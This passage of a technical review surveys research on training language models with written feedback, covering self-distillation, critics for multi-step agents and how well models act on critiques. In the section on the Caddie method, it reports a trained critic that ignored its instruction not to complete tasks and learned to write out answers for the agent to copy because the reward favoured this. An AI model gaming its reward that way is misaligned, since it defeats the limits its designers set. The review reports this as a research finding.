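The 16-point lead over GRPO is hard to credit to the critique alone, because the teacher had its thinking mode on and the student had it off, the same arrangement that accounted for most of OPSD's gains. The five-point lead over reference solutions is a fairer measure of the critique's value, because both versions used that arrangement. But it comes from one small model and 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each measure.

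Reference solutions could be more harmful with SDPO's reverse KL than with the forward KL used in this experiment. Suppose a student solves a problem by the textbook method 2% of the time, solves it by another correct method 28% of the time, and gets it wrong 70% of the time. After reading the textbook solution, the teacher uses the textbook method 45% of the time, uses the other method 1% of the time, and is wrong 54% of the time. The teacher is right more often than the student (46% versus 30%), but a small reverse-KL step lowers the student's success rate, because its use of the other method falls much faster than its use of the textbook method rises.

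Raw error messages often show that an attempt failed without explaining why. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, found that SDPO learned much less when it made only one attempt per problem and so had no successful attempts to show the teacher. Their method, RESD, has the model explain each failure in writing and adds general lessons to a lasting list. The teacher sees both, along with the raw feedback. RESD removes lessons that later explanations mark as harmful at least as often as helpful.

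On a task in an unfamiliar programming language, a version of SDPO solved 0.6% of the test problems and RESD solved 35.8%. With written explanations, the model learned much of what it had failed to learn from error messages alone, though an explanation that misdiagnosed the error could distort the grade of every token.

### The loss of expressed uncertainty

SDPO produced short, confident answers in chemistry, but in mathematics such answers came with lower accuracy. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lower accuracy to the loss of phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps", which reasoning models use to express doubt and start checking their work.

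A teacher model that is given the solution has little need to check its reasoning. On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model working without help averaged 13,054 tokens per problem, including 182 uses of ten words that signal doubt. With the full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and nine uses of those words. A student model that copies this style stops checking its steps, even though it doesn't have the solution that made checking unnecessary for the teacher.

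Kim and colleagues first tested this with ordinary fine-tuning on two sets of 800 correct answers. The model scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME before fine-tuning, 51.0% after fine-tuning on answers written without help, and 20.2% after fine-tuning on answers written with the solution in view.

SDPO had a milder version of the same effect. When the teacher saw full solutions, including the reasoning behind them, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%. When the teacher saw only the final write-up, accuracy still fell, but by less. GRPO slightly improved the same model. Updating the teacher during training made the results worse, because a more confident student then produced an even more confident teacher.

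Shorter answers may also leave out useful working, so the missing expressions of doubt aren't necessarily the cause of the drop in accuracy. To check, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This suggests that losing these words does some harm by itself but probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

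The harm went unnoticed earlier partly because the training problems lacked variety. The chemistry questions came in only six main types, and the coding test reused its training problems. A model can learn a direct route to the answer on such problems, so it has little need to check itself. In training runs on 1 to 512 mathematics problems, SDPO learned quickly with up to 128 problems and shortened answers by up to a factor of eight. At 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new problems, it did worse than the untrained model at every training-set size, including the full set of about 14,000.

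These teachers had complete solutions, so the 40% drop doesn't show what effect critiques would have. The results suggest that less revealing feedback is safer, and a critique such as "line 12 divides by zero" reveals much less than a finished function. But a step-aligned critique that then completes the solution, like Kara and Ersoy's, could have the same side effect.

### Using the teacher only when rewards give no signal

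Robert and Qader count more than 200 works on this kind of self-distillation by August 2026. They identify the main failure as collapse, where the range of ways a model can reason gradually narrows. Researchers try to prevent it by adjusting which tokens get the most weight, what the teacher sees, or how the teacher's influence changes during training.

*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach. It uses self-distillation, with a teacher that sees a correct solution, only when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO has no signal. If any attempt succeeds, it uses GRPO for the whole group. With a success rate of $p$ and $K$ attempts, the chance of needing the teacher is $(1-p)^K$. For 16 attempts, this is 18.5% at a success rate of 10% and 2.8% at 20%, so the teacher is used less often as the model improves.

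A simple model shows why fading helps. Suppose that the teacher's ideal weights differ from the reward's ideal weights by $b$, and that training minimises the reward loss plus $\lambda$ times the distillation loss. Near the optimum, if both losses are quadratic with the same curvature, the student settles at a distance of

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,b$$

from the best weights. With equal emphasis on both, it stays halfway between the two however long it trains. The error disappears only if $\lambda$ shrinks to zero or the teacher was right all along.

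On the science questions, I-SDPO averaged 70.3% after two passes through the training data, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. GRPO caught up with SDPO on the same benchmark when Adhinarta's team trained for longer, so some of I-SDPO's lead may come from learning faster. The rule depends on a reliable test of success and, in this version, on a correct solution for each problem. A coding agent with only error messages would have the test but not the solution, so when every attempt fails, it would need to get its grades from feedback like RESD's.

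## How does language feedback help on tasks of many steps?

Most of the methods so far evaluate a single answer, and SDPO can grade that answer token by token. An agent that browses the web, calls tools or deals with a customer instead produces a trajectory, a sequence of actions and replies from the environment that can run to dozens of steps. Often its only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end. After a 0, any step could have caused the failure, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which one did.

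### One failure, many possible causes

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) describes an agent that handles requests for an online shop. A customer wants a new delivery address and a different watch on the same order. The agent changes the watch first, which locks the address, so it has to pass the customer to a human. The table simplifies this failure and uses invented comments. Its advantage values assume that two of eight attempts succeeded.

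| Step | Result | GRPO's advantage | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the customer | Found | −0.58 | Useful |
| 2. Open the order | Address and watch can both still change | −0.58 | Useful |
| 3. Change the watch | Done, and the address locks | −0.58 | "Change the address first, because changing the item locks it." |
| 4. Change the address | Rejected | −0.58 | Right request, too late |
| 5. Transfer to a human | Task fails | −0.58 | No better option left |

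GRPO penalises every step equally, as it does every token in a single answer, so it needs many attempts to distinguish good steps from bad ones. The comments show the difference after one attempt, and the third comment also suggests a better action, which the agent may never have tried.

Changing the watch at step 3 looks like progress because the customer asked for it. Only a critic that has seen or can predict step 4 has reason to object.

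*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CriticSearch, which turns comments like these into a reward for each turn. A fixed language model reviews a finished search with access to the correct answer and judges each query. The same paper introduces PROVER, in which the judge only picks out a stretch of the trajectory that seems important. The agent then makes fresh attempts from that point to measure how much the stretch mattered.

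### Marking the useful steps

An older approach keeps the good steps as training data and drops the rest. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, tested it in three environments: the simulated homes of ALFWorld; ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out simple experiments by typing commands; and Touchdown, where it follows directions through Google Street View, with the images converted to text. The method has four stages:

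1. A small model with 770 million parameters learns to imitate existing demonstrations, then attempts the tasks.
2. GPT-4 reads stretches of 20 steps, including their results, and lists the steps that helped.
3. A second small model, the Language Feedback Model, learns to reproduce these judgements one step at a time.
4. The first model attempts more tasks and trains on the steps that the feedback model marks as useful, along with the demonstrations.

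| Training data | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Plus actions that GPT-4 suggested | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Plus steps marked as useful | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| Plus useful steps from the test environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |

All the scores come from test environments that the demonstrations didn't cover. Feedback on attempts in the training environments raised the scores by only one or two points. The larger gains in the last row came from letting the agent practise in the test environments, without rewards or demonstrations. That would suit an agent that can explore its environment before it starts work, but it is an easier test than working in an environment the agent hasn't seen before.

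GPT-4 was much better at judging actions than at choosing them. It completed at most 3.2% of the tasks when it acted alone, and its suggested actions made the small model worse in two environments. Judging and suggesting had the same limit of 100,000 output tokens, which favours judging because listing step numbers takes fewer tokens than listing actions. But when GPT-4 suggested actions for as many steps as it had judged, the results were even worse. ScienceWorld offers about 1,900 possible actions at a typical step, so judging one action is much easier than finding the best one.

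The judge still has to be accurate. In a small manual check, 78% to 100% of the steps that GPT-4 marked as useful were useful, depending on the environment. For the open model Llama 2, the range was 32% to 48%, partly because it marked opening and closing irrelevant cupboards as useful. Training on Llama 2's judgements lowered the ALFWorld score to 56.0%, well below the result from demonstrations alone.

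Zhong and colleagues also trained a feedback model that explains its yes-or-no judgements, but the agent learns only from the judgements. In the watch example, the agent would imitate steps 1 and 2 but not step 3, and nothing would teach it to change the address first.

*Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Communication Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning through Communication, a method that stores written feedback and rewards in a shared buffer for training. The method beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.6% to 12% on four datasets, including ALFWorld and HotpotQA. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the written feedback from that of the rewards.

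### Values written in words

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to trace a late failure back to an early mistake. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The Bellman equation links the value of each state to that of the next:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. If the agent usually fails once the address is locked, the value of that state falls, and the value of changing the watch falls after it. This kind of update, known as temporal-difference learning, needs only one step of experience at a time, because the estimate for the next state stands in for the rest of the trajectory.

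A value of 0.1 gives the agent no clue that the address is locked. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the number with a description of what is likely to happen and why. (The definitions go back to an earlier 2024 paper of the same title.) Their version of the Bellman equation is

$$V^L(s_t) \approx G_1\!\left(\left\{G_2\!\left(d_t^{\,n},\, V^L(s_{t+1}^{\,n})\right)\right\}_{n=1}^{K}\right).$$

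Here $d_t^{\,n}$ describes one step in words. $G_2$ replaces the plus sign and merges this description with the description of what comes next. $G_1$ replaces the average and summarises $K$ of these merged texts. A language model implements both functions. To choose an action, the model reads the descriptions for several candidate actions and reasons about which is best.

In a maze experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the agent's average reward was −27.1 when it acted directly. The average fell to −33.6 when the agent compared evaluations that the model wrote without looking ahead, and rose to −12.2 when it first tried each action eight times and looked three steps ahead. Written evaluations helped in this maze only when they contained new information about what would happen.

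Training worked better than prompting in Breakthrough, a board game that language models have little knowledge of. A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on games played by a strong search program to write evaluations of positions. It identified the side with the advantage more than 85% of the time, compared with 61% for the best prompted model and 50% for guessing. These games are small, though, and the approach relies on collecting many attempts and fitting them into a prompt, which gets harder as trajectories get longer.

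### Natural Language Actor-Critic

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a critic that evaluates its actions. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC; Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since revised), one language model serves as both actor and critic, with a different prompt for each. NLAC trains the critic to predict what will happen after an action, so it doesn't need a fresh set of attempts for each evaluation.

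The critic first predicts in a few sentences what will happen after the action, up to success or failure. It then judges whether the action was the best one and, if not, suggests an improvement based on the prediction. The method can sample several futures and weigh them together, but the experiments sampled only one.

Training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, which contains the whole history so far. The software stores the action, the reply and any reward.
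2. A slowly changing copy of the model reads the next state, $s_{t+1}$, and predicts how the task will go from there.
3. The model combines the actual reply with this prediction into one description, with more emphasis on the reply. This is the language Bellman backup.
4. The critic trains to write that description when it sees only $s_t$ and $a_t$.
5. The critic comments on an action from the current policy, and the model writes a replacement, $a_t^r$, with the comment in view.
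6. The policy trains to write the replacement without the comment.

The losses for steps 4 and 6 are

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \text{KL}\!\left(\mathcal{B}_L M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\big\|\,M_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t^r\mid s_t).$$

$M_\theta$ is the critic's distribution over predictions, $\bar\theta$ is the weights of the slow copy, and $\mathcal{B}_L$ is the backup. The second loss is a form of self-distillation, like the training on revisions in earlier sections, except that the model also had to learn to write the critiques.

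Neither loss needs a complete trajectory from the current policy. A stored step remains useful after the policy has changed, because the critic makes a new prediction from $s_{t+1}$ and the policy proposes a new action in $s_t$. Learning from an older policy's experience is called off-policy learning, and it matters because collecting trajectories is often the slowest part of training.

Suppose NLAC trains on the failed watch order. At first the critic predicts that the agent will change the watch at step 3, then change the address, and that the customer will be satisfied. But the address change is rejected at step 4, so the critic learns that attempting it in that state will fail. The next time the critic trains on step 3, the reply is still "watch changed", but the prediction from the following state is now a failure. The new target for step 3 therefore includes the locked address, and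 the critic can recommend changing the address first. The model writes that action as the replacement, and the policy trains on it. At steps 1 and 2 the critic's evaluation is favorable, so the model copies the original action and the policy learns to repeat it, even though the attempt as a whole failed.

The lesson moved back one step in this example. If the mistake had come 20 steps before the rejection, the warning might have to pass through 20 summaries, and any of them could leave it out.

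Hong and colleagues prove that the trained critic ranks actions in the same order as their true values if three assumptions hold: the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, combining two descriptions adds up those features correctly, and the critic's text preserves the order. They also prove that the policy becomes optimal, assuming that a revision never makes an action worse. They accept that such assumptions are hard to ensure in practice. Still, their analysis covers tasks of many steps, while the main formal model of learning from language feedback, by Xu and colleagues, covers one action at a time.

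The tests included 20 Questions, in which the agent has to identify a hidden object, and τ-bench, in which it does customer service. In τ-bench the agent talks to a simulated customer, changes database records and has to follow the company's rules. Training used only retail scenarios, so the airline scores also measure transfer to a new domain.

| Method | 20 Questions, 7B model | Retail, 7B | 20 Questions, 32B model | Retail, 32B | Airline, 32B |
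|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| PPO (numerical critic) | 17.2% | 31% | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| Self-distillation from other attempts | 10.4% | 24% | 26.8% | 35% | 29% |
| Natural Language RL | 25.8% | 25% | 31.8% | 44% | 31% |
| NLAC, choosing among sampled actions | 24.2% | 29% | 31.4% | 51% | 36% |
| NLAC | 26.0% | 42% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |
| NLAC, half of each batch from old data | 26.4% | 39% | 30.8% | 58% | 41% |

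NLAC scores ten points higher than GRPO on retail with the smaller model. With the larger model, it scores four points higher than PPO on retail and two points higher on airline, where each score has a sampling error of about two points. As expected, it has no advantage on competition mathematics, because the agent takes only one action there.

Reusing old data halved the number of fresh attempts needed, with little or no loss in performance. Hong and colleagues report that this approach needed up to nine times fewer fresh attempts than GRPO and PPO on τ-bench, because those methods often discard groups in which nearly every attempt fails.

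One version of NLAC uses the critic's text only to pick the best of several sampled actions, instead of writing a better one. Without revision, this version scored 13 points lower than full NLAC on retail with the small model and 5 points lower with the large one. Revision made much less difference in 20 Questions.

The critic predicts success only moderately well. Hong and colleagues had another model convert the critic's comments into probabilities, then measured how much of the variation in outcomes those probabilities explained. On new attempts at the retail tasks the critic had trained on, they explained 33%, up from 18% before training, but a numerical critic trained on the same trajectories explained 41%. If text has an advantage, it lies in describing what the policy should change.

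Training was also unstable. In every run, the model eventually lost its ability to follow the prompts for its other roles, and its score collapsed to zero. The team stopped training before that point. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse but barely improved the final scores.

### Critics that learn from the agent's success

NLAC trains the critic to predict what will happen. Polezhaev and colleagues instead train it to write whatever advice leads the agent to succeed. Their method, Caddie, leaves the agent's weights fixed:

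1. The agent works on a task until a randomly chosen step.
2. The critic reads the trajectory so far and writes 16 different pieces of advice.
3. The agent continues from the same point once with each piece, until the task ends.
4. Each piece of advice receives the agent's final reward, and a variant of GRPO updates the critic.

All 16 continuations share their earlier steps, so a difference in outcome can come only from the advice or from chance. The method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, but no model critiques or labels for individual steps. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

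The main tests used ALFWorld and MuSiQue. Each MuSiQue question requires two to four connected facts, which the agent searched for either in 20 supplied passages or in Wikipedia. Both the agent and the trained critic were 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

| Critic | MuSiQue, 20 passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
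| Kimi K3, untrained | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The trained critic more than doubled the success rate in every setting. It easily beat Kimi K3, a much larger model given only a prompt, with the 20 passages and in ALFWorld, but its lead with Wikipedia was within the margin of error.

The advice also helped other agents. Kimi K3 answered 38.6% of the 20-passage questions without a critic, 30.2% with an untrained copy of itself as critic, and 51.0% with the small trained critic. So a strong model's advice can do harm if the model hasn't been trained to advise. The trained critic also helped a 27-billion-parameter agent with customer service, which was not part of the critic's training. The agent's score rose from 50.3% to 58.1% on retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on airline tasks. Those tests had only 40 and 20 tasks, and the reported errors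 include variation between repeated runs but not variation from the choice of tasks.

The timing of advice made a large difference. With the small agent and the 20 passages, a single piece of advice led to a success rate of 17.8% when given at step 3 and 30.9% when given at step 4. Some of these effects have clear causes. In one airline task, advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database record, but by step 3 the agent might already have committed to that record. Polezhaev and colleagues couldn't explain other timing effects.

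Part of the gain probably comes from the critic making decisions for the agent. The critic was instructed not to complete the task, but in the watch example it named a function to call and filled in the new address, and in two web-search examples it supplied the agent's answer. On mathematics problems, the critic learned within a few hundred training steps to write out solutions for the agent to copy. The reward encourages this because no advice can earn more than a correct answer that the agent always copies.

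### Words, numbers and extra computation

A critic adds calls to a language model, and extra calls can help regardless of the feedback's content. The untrained Qwen3-4B critic is a good control for this because it uses the same model and the same limit on requests. It helped far less with the 20 passages and slightly hurt performance in ALFWorld, so extra computation at test time doesn't explain Caddie's gains.

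When Polezhaev and colleagues trained the agent itself on the 20-passage questions, it reached 49.7% without a critic, slightly better than the untrained agent with a trained critic. Adding a critic trained for this improved agent raised the result to 63.6%. Training the agent and training a critic therefore complement each other, but the final system has two trained models instead of one. They didn't test whether a numerical critic that picks the best of several continuations would do as well with the same amount of computation, and they say their results don't establish a general advantage for language over scores.

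Numerical methods for assigning credit are improving too. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a critic to predict the chance of success after each step and gives those predictions less weight where they seem unreliable. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no critic. It mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, based on the probability the model assigned to its response at that step. It had the highest average success of the methods compared on ALFWorld and WebShop, and added almost no overhead.

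NLAC's policy acts alone after training, so all the extra computation happens during training. Hong and colleagues gave each method the same number of training steps, but NLAC also writes a prediction, a target and a revision at each step. In the self-distillation baseline, the model revises its action after reading other attempts instead of a critique, but the main comparison has no version that revises without any feedback. That control could matter a great deal, since a bare instruction to improve produced about half of the gain in Scheurer and colleagues' summaries.

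## Do models act on the feedback they are given?

A critique helps only if the agent's next attempt reflects it. Suppose the coding agent reads "If there are no orders, return 0 before you divide" and then submits the same function again. The feedback was fine, but the agent's uptake (how fully it acts on what it reads) was poor. A low final score could result from poor feedback or poor uptake, and a high one may only mean that the agent had many attempts.

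### Critics that know the answer

To isolate how well models use feedback, researchers can make the feedback as good as possible. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer, the full solution where one existed, and all the solver's earlier attempts. The critic explained what had gone wrong without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if the critic included it anyway. The solver had up to ten attempts at each question, across nine tasks that included competition mathematics, science questions, trivia and five-digit multiplication.

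For each task, the team also estimated a ceiling, the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Poor feedback lowers this ceiling. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the ceiling. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 percentage points short on the 2024 AIME, or roughly five to seven of its 30 questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they ended 3 to 8 points short.

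A language model then sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels.

The problem is clearest on multiple-choice questions. The general-knowledge test MMLU has four options per question, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. To force variety, Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded any that the solver had already given, which raised accuracy but not to the ceiling.

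They looked for a cause and found no support for four likely ones:

- **Overconfidence.** The average probability of the tokens in a model's first answer didn't predict whether it would later correct that answer.
- **Familiarity.** Models were no more stubborn about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages.
- **Complexity.** The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little relation to stubbornness.
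- **Particular questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

Token probability is a rough measure of confidence, so the first result is weaker than it appears. The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from the Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. These models are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models, although the experimental design is still good.

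### Feedback or just another attempt?

Some of the improvement in such experiments would happen without any feedback, as with Huang and colleagues' retries. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues measured how much in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026). They used 13 open-weight models, each as both solver and critic, and allowed ten attempts. The table shows how many percentage points the later attempts added.

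| Task | Retrying without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming contests | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced about half of the largest gains. Feedback from the same model added only a few points, which is consistent with the earlier doubts about self-correction. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best critic for each solver after seeing the results.

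The choice of solver affected gains much more than the choice of critic, accounting for 77% to 96% of the variation compared with 1% to 12%. Some solvers may benefit more from retrying, so these figures don't measure uptake alone. First-attempt accuracy was a poor guide to later gains. On three of the four tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems at the first attempt than Gemma4-31B, yet Gemma usually gained more and finished ahead.

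Models that were better at solving problems were also not reliably better critics. For a given solver, the critic with the lower first-attempt accuracy led to better results in 29% to 41% of comparisons, depending on the task.

### Seq@K: scoring a model on its revisions

Benchmarks often report Pass@K, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent attempts. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, propose a counterpart for revision. Seq@K is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. If $x$ is the task, $y_t$ the attempt in round $t$ and $f_t$ the feedback on it, the two differ only in what the model sees:

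$$\text{Pass@}K:\; y_t \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x), \qquad \text{Seq@}K:\; y_t \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x, y_1, f_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, f_{t-1}).$$

If the coding agent writes a correct `average_order` 25% of the time, five independent attempts include a correct one about 76% of the time. If it never returns 0 for a new customer, all five attempts fail, but a single critique may be enough to fix the error.

Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on seven benchmarks. The models are much newer than Jiang's, though stronger ones have appeared since. The table shows results with five attempts on two of the benchmarks. AdvancedIF tests whether models follow complex instructions, and DKR tests reasoning with specialist knowledge. A response passes only if it meets every requirement in the grading rubric.

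| Model | AdvancedIF, Pass@5 | AdvancedIF, Seq@5 | DKR, Pass@5 | DKR, Seq@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 93% | 14% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 100% | 7% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 97% | 14% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 97% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 80% | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 83% | 100% | 7% | 39% |

With feedback, Sonnet 4.6 moved from last place to a tie for first on AdvancedIF, partly because the test became too easy to separate the top four models, which all reached 100%. DKR is more informative. Independent attempts solved at most 14% of its tasks, while feedback raised Opus 4.7 from 2 of 28 tasks to 14. The exact ranking on DKR deserves little weight, because there were only 28 tasks and the critics differed from model to model.

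Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the gain from extra independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08). The 95% interval is wide, from −0.47 to +0.31, but there is no sign of the strong positive correlation that would make Pass@K a good substitute for measuring the gain from feedback.

This can matter to someone choosing a model. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tries out four models on ten coding tasks and then uses the best one with feedback on new tasks. On the benchmark HumanEval Pro, models chosen by Pass@5 solved 71% of the new tasks, and those chosen by Seq@3 solved 97%. The trial runs for Seq@3 also cost less.

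### How revisions fail

The simplest failure is to submit the same answer again. In the coding tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, so only some of the models have this weakness.

In one case, the task description gave the wrong name for a function, and the error message showed the name that the tests expected, `any_account_below_zero`. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its code twice without changes. On its fourth attempt, it attributed the mismatch to a copying error in the task but kept the old name, and its fifth attempt was the same as its first.

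Having the failed attempt in the prompt may be one cause, given models' tendency to copy from it, which Kara and Ersoy observed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six very small models were to repeat a failed tool call before and after the call and its error message appeared in the prompt. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the increase in log-probability, and the content of the error message had little influence.

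Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had failed removed about three quarters of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was then given the same prompt that had produced the error. All six models had fewer than two billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones. The effect might explain why Qwen3 Coder Flash repeats itself, but nobody has shown this.

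Other revisions change something the feedback didn't mention. In an AdvancedIF task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs who had to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In each of its four revisions, the model still answered the question and changed only the job it recommended, at one point from live event painting to pet portraits.

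To estimate how common such failures are, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions. By its labels, 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. A second model gave the same label to 80% of a sample, so these figures are rough.

A revision that addresses all of the feedback can still fail by breaking something that worked before. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast against 18 requirements, and none of its five attempts met them all. The first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. The second failed 8, 11 and 16, the third failed 4 and 16, and the fourth failed only 4. The fifth fixed 4 but failed 11, which the fourth had met.

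Long lists of requirements are hard to satisfy this way because each revision can break requirements that the response already meets. If a revision has a 3% chance of breaking each of 17 such requirements, and the risks are independent, it will break at least one about 40% of the time. This problem was less severe on coding tasks than on AdvancedIF and DKR.

### What the critic knows

Feedback also fails for reasons other than poor uptake. On DKR, Yen and colleagues varied what the critic knew and measured how many of the first attempt's missed requirements the best later attempt met.

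| What the model receives after a failure | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Only the news that it failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Critiques written without the rubric were no better than no feedback. The critic probably objected to things the grader didn't check, or missed things it did check. A critic with the rubric can tell the model what the grader checks, which makes the test easier, but feedback from real users often tells the model what they want too. For example, the developers who want `average_order` to return 0 for a new customer know that requirement and can state it in their feedback.

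Giving the critic the correct answer had a similar effect in one of Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, raising the Gemma models' final accuracy on the linguistic puzzles from 20% to 46%. On the programming problems, where the critic already saw test results, a reference solution made almost no difference. This helps explain how the critic's knowledge can be important even though critics accounted for little of the variation in gains. Which model writes the feedback matters less when all the critics have the same information, but giving the critic information that the solver lacks can help a great deal.

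Telling a model only that its solution failed can help if the model can work out what went wrong and how to fix it. On the two coding benchmarks, Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when told "your solution failed" than with independent attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained at most about three points.

### Feedback from real users

People who use chatbots often give feedback unprompted, by pointing out a mistake or rephrasing a request. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected 1,000 such cases from real conversations, leaving out feedback that reflected only personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. A model then tried to improve each criticised response, once with the feedback and once without it.

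When the models retried without seeing the users' complaints, a large one (Gemini 3 Flash) resolved 70% of the issues and a small one (Qwen3-8B) resolved 26%. When they were given the complaints, these shares rose to 89% and 53%, so the small model still left nearly half of the issues unresolved.

To decide whether each issue was resolved, another model checked whether the new response addressed the feedback. This check favours responses written with access to the feedback. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the model's decisions (kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

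In a second, more reliable experiment (kappa 0.81), the researchers planted errors in good responses, so they knew what needed fixing. Feedback raised the large model's repair rate from 86% to 96%. For the small model, explaining how to fix the error added 32 points, describing the problem added 17, and saying only that the response was wrong added 10.

The study also found a reason why other researchers may have underestimated user feedback. Researchers often ask a language model which of two responses is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this for the real conversations in which only the response written with feedback had resolved the issue. The judge chose that response 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. It seemed to favour changes of style. Judges did worst on errors that a capable model couldn't fix unaided, perhaps because a model that doesn't notice an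 error also doesn't notice its correction.

### Can training improve uptake?

Jiang and colleagues suspected that better uptake would require training, which they couldn't afford to try. Two papers from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind have since tried it. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, turn ordinary problems into conversations between a student and a critic, which they call the teacher:

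1. The student attempts a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. If the answer is wrong, the critic comments on it. The critic can be a copy of the same model, but it also sees the correct solution or the test results. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer.
3. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its prompt.
4. The student gets a reward of 1 if it finds the answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning updates its weights.

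This resembles the two-attempt training that Song and colleagues tested, but the goal here is better revision instead of better first answers.

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. With feedback, the trained model did nearly as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a separate set of applied mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers helped only slightly. The ability to use feedback also carried over to other kinds of task. In the first three rows of the table, a critic gave the feedback, while in the others the model acted in an environment for many turns.

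| Task | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
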